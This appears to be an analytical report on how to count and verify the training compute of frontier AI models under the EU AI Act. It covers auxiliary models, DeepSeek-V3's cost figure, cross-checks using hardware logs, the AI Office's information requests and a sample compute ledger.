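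A limit on pretraining alone would make such models more attractive. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist for limits based partly on pretraining loss, which doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. As 机器之心 summarises the argument, laboratories facing such a limit would turn to smaller base models and train them much harder with reinforcement learning. That would raise r, and with it the compute for scoring. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower pretraining loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902), so a limit on loss would have stopped it first, even though it scores lower on Anthropic's capability index (137 against 149).

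## Checking a reported total

A reviewer given a single compute figure can check whether it is physically possible and roughly fits the model's size. The reviewer usually can't tell from the figure whether it includes the auxiliary models, because even a large omission can be smaller than the estimate's normal error. Checking for omissions requires a ledger with one line per auxiliary model, which no frontier developer appears to publish.

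### Common faults

All of these faults can occur in an honest count, though a developer could also commit the last two on purpose.

| Fault | How it shows | What to ask or do |
|---|---|---|
| Running compute left out | The total is exactly 6 × parameters × pretraining tokens, although the model went through reinforcement learning | Ask what scored the rollouts and how many tokens it processed |
| Shared base counted twice | The total is about double the pretraining compute, and an auxiliary model is as large as the main model | Ask which checkpoint the auxiliary model started from |
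| Integrated encoder missing | The model accepts images or sound, but the calculation covers only the language model | Trace where the encoder's weights came from |
| FLOP confused with FLOP per second | A frontier model's total is below about 10^22, or the unit mentions time | Multiply by the training time in seconds |
| Work moved into an exempt helper | The model is much stronger than others with similar compute | Ask for the training compute of every teacher and reward model |
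| Helper released openly so that it becomes exempt | A "public" model or dataset came from the same developer or a partner shortly before the project | Compare the release date with the date of the first training job |

Confusing a total with a speed usually produces an absurd number. The 2,048 H800 chips that trained DeepSeek-V3 have a combined peak speed of about 2 × 10^18 FLOP per second, and reporting that number as the model's training total would understate the total by a factor of more than a million.

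*DeepResearchEval* (2026) includes a statement that DeepSeek-V3 took "2,788M" GPU hours to train. The correct figure is 2.788 million. Training for 2,788 million GPU hours would take 155 years on V3's cluster. An automated fact-checker caught the error, but it also wrongly reported that the V3 paper gives no dollar cost.

The last fault depends on the rule. In the EU, releasing a model's weights doesn't exempt the compute used to train them if they end up in the main model. But the European Commission's exemption for publicly accessible synthetic data doesn't require a minimum time between publishing the data and training on it. A developer could qualify by publishing a dataset the day before training starts, although its competitors would then get the data too. The six-month rule that Casper and colleagues suggest would close this gap.

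### The DeepSeek-V3 cost figure

The best-known disputed total is the cost of training DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek's technical report (2024) lists three stages and assumes that renting an H800 costs $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
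| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Casper and colleagues argue that the figure is misleadingly low because it omits the training of V3's teacher, R1. They are right about the omission, but DeepSeek stated that the total covers "only the official training of DeepSeek-V3" and excludes earlier research and trial experiments, and it described the distillation openly. Still, DeepSeek didn't list R1 among the exclusions, and the summary's claim that V3 needed only 2.788 million hours for its "full training" makes the total sound broader than the table supports.

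DeepSeek also used models other than R1. It trained expert models for areas such as mathematics and coding, used them to generate training examples, and kept only the good ones. An older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote answers for creative writing and simple questions. A reward model trained from V3's fine-tuned checkpoints scored rollouts, and V3 itself judged some open-ended answers by voting. The 5,000 hours of post-training may include some of this work, but the table doesn't list it separately.

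How much the omissions matter depends on what the total is for. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The earlier estimate for R1-Zero put its reinforcement learning at a fifth of pretraining compute. If the teacher's reinforcement learning took the same share, and the teacher started from V3's base as the released R1 did, counting the teacher's training would raise the total to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. At V3's utilisation and rental price, the extra compute would cost only about $1.1 million. The claim by Casper and colleagues that the real cost was "much greater" therefore probably depends more on the excluded research than on the teacher.

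The EU guidelines exempt the compute used to train the teacher but count the compute used to generate non-public examples, including rejected ones. Suppose the teacher and experts were the size of V3 and together generated ten 10,000-token answers for each of a million prompts. That would take 7.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.2 percent of V3's pretraining compute. A cost figure can therefore be close to a correct EU compute count even if it is a poor measure of what the whole project took.

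### Comparing the two methods

Hardware logs set a ceiling on the estimate from parameters and tokens, because chips can't exceed their peak speed. The easiest way to compare them is to calculate the utilisation that the estimate implies:

Implied utilisation = FLOP from the model ÷ (chip hours × 3,600 × peak speed per chip)

V3's pretraining hours allow at most 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP at the H800's 16-bit peak, so the estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 implies 35 percent utilisation, which is normal. Utilisation above 100 percent means that the estimate is too high, some hours are missing or the peak speed is for the wrong number format. Utilisation far below the normal range may mean that the chips also ran something the estimate leaves out, such as a verifier, or that they spent much of their time generating text.

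The number format matters for V3 because DeepSeek did much of the training in 8-bit format. The ceiling at the 8-bit peak is 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold. Erben and colleagues would use that peak for mixed formats. With an assumed utilisation of 30 to 50 percent, it gives 5.7 to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, up to almost three times the estimate from the model. A reviewer should therefore ask for measured utilisation before treating such a gap as suspicious.

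*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses formulas to independently estimate that training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. Its cost estimate is $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's, mainly because it assumes a lower price for computation. Chip hours are therefore a better basis for comparison than dollars. The agreement makes the reported hours credible for the work they cover, but it can't show whether they leave out a teacher model's compute.

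The average gap that Erben and colleagues found across 23 models was 1.4-fold, with a spread of 0.68, so a twofold gap is not unusual. They would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. Omitting an auxiliary model that adds 30 percent would not stand out from the ordinary gap. If a reward model ran on a separate cluster, a provider could leave it out of both estimates, and the two estimates would still agree.

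They also suggest taking the harmonic mean of the two results as the final figure. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower estimate than the ordinary average is, which can put a total below a threshold. For estimates of 8 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25, it gives 9.6 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold of 10^25, while the ordinary average is exactly at the threshold. A reviewer should ask for both estimates and an explanation of the gap.

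Cloud companies can provide a more independent ceiling, because their billing records show how many chips a developer rented and for how long. But a developer can split work between several cloud companies or own its data centres. Erben and colleagues also note that about 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe, and suggest that developers could voluntarily request their billing records as proof of compliance.

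### Comparing capability with declared compute

A model that performs far better than expected for its declared compute deserves a closer look. Erben and colleagues propose using this comparison to spot-check models supposedly well below a threshold. The comparison requires no confidential information, but a surprising result has many possible explanations.

DeepSeek-V3 would have failed a check against Llama 3.1 405B. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that Llama took 30.84 million GPU hours, 11 times as many as V3, for comparable or worse performance. A reviewer comparing the two might have accused DeepSeek of hiding 90 percent of its compute. The paper attributes V3's efficiency partly to its mixture-of-experts design and low-precision training, and mentions that some people doubted DeepSeek's numbers.

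The pattern of scores is more informative. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 and Llama were almost equal on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, at 88.5 and 88.6. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, V3 scored 90.2 and Llama 73.8. We would expect a teacher that is good at reasoning to produce an advantage concentrated in mathematics. In DeepSeek's test on V2.5, the teacher's data raised the MATH-500 score from 74.6 to 83.2. Such a pattern can't show how much compute the teacher took, but it gives a reviewer a reason to ask whether a teacher was used.

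### What the AI Office can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to request information from providers, evaluate their models, require changes and have a model recalled from the market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that refusing an information request can itself lead to a fine. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission can first repeat an unanswered request, and that a provider risks the fine if it still doesn't answer.

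The AI Act gives the AI Office a clear basis for asking about compute. Erben and colleagues explain that the Act requires technical documentation to include the computational resources used, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. Their list of supporting records also covers the chips assigned to each training phase, measured utilisation, the model's architecture and the assumptions behind the estimate.

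For auxiliary models, the most useful document on their list is probably a diagram of how data moves between training phases, because it should show every model that supplied data or scores. The guidelines don't require a compute figure for each auxiliary model, so the AI Office would have to request them.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties. Euractiv lists the subjects as protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators, monitoring of use, and copyright. According to the summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November concerned safety incidents and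 reports that new models are harder to monitor.

None of these accounts mentions training compute, but they give the subjects of the requests and not every question, so the requests may still have covered it. Uuk also reports on an open letter urging the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, such as those about compute use, because the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

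### A model ledger

Casper and colleagues recommend itemised reports that an auditor can check, with a justification for every estimate and exemption, much like the financial reports companies file. The table below applies this idea to a hypothetical main model with 100 billion active parameters. Pretraining took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and generating 300 billion tokens of rollouts and training on them took another 0.24 × 10^24. The table is in units of 10^22 FLOP, so the EU threshold is 1,000 and the main model alone accounts for 924.

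| Auxiliary model and purpose | Base (inherited compute) | Own training | Running | Reuse | Counted in the EU | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder: reads images | None (0) | 3.1 | 0.2 | Other companies' models | 3.3 | Its weights are in the released model |
| Classifier: selects pages from a private crawl | Open model (5.4) | 0.03 | 3.0 | Two sister models | 3.0, by inference | Selection improves capability; own training probably exempt |
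| Reward model: scores half the rollouts | Main model (900, already in the total) | 0.1 | 3.0 | None | 3.0, by inference | Scores shape the updates; own training exempt |
| Verifier: judges the other half | Another company's open model (480) | 0.1 | 2.6 | Next main model | 2.6, by inference | As for the reward model; own training probably exempt |
| Safety classifier: screens users' messages | Open model (72) | 0.0001 | 580 a year | All products | 0 | Runs after release and adds no capability |

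The counted items add 11.9, for a total of 936, or 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP. A reviewer who disagrees with an entry can recalculate the total without asking for new data. Leaving out the three inferred items gives 927. Adding the verifier's inherited compute gives 1,416, well above the threshold, so the reason for excluding it deserves more scrutiny than the exact size of the classifier. Each line should also cite the relevant job records and give the release date of any open model or dataset.

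### What developers publish

*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, collects the training figures that developers have disclosed. Most are single totals, such as 2.1 million H100 hours for OpenAI's gpt-oss. The entry for V3 is unusually detailed because it separates three stages. None of the entries lists a reward model, verifier or filter separately. Some research papers give the compute for one kind of helper, as O'Brien and colleagues did for each step of their data filter, but this falls far short of a full breakdown for a frontier model.

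A precise-looking figure may still need interpretation. The guide gives 258,048 H800 hours for the reinforcement learning of MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model. That is exactly 512 chips multiplied by 21 days of 24 hours, so it seems to cover all the time MiniMax had the chips, including any idle time and any time spent running a scoring model on them.

*Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) gives an example of an itemised account from a much smaller project. It divides the total cost of $7,703 into GPU time and the use of each outside model, and explains how the researchers measured each part. They counted the GPU time their jobs used, mostly from scheduler logs, instead of the time they held the machine. Some early jobs had no central log, and the researchers estimate that including them would raise the 2,020 GPU hours by about 6 percent.

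The account also separates tokens that a model had to process from tokens whose stored results it could reuse. Only 1.41 billion of the 75.1 billion tokens sent through DeepSeek's service needed new processing. Applying the forward-pass formula to all 75.1 billion would overestimate the compute used to run the model by a factor of about 50.
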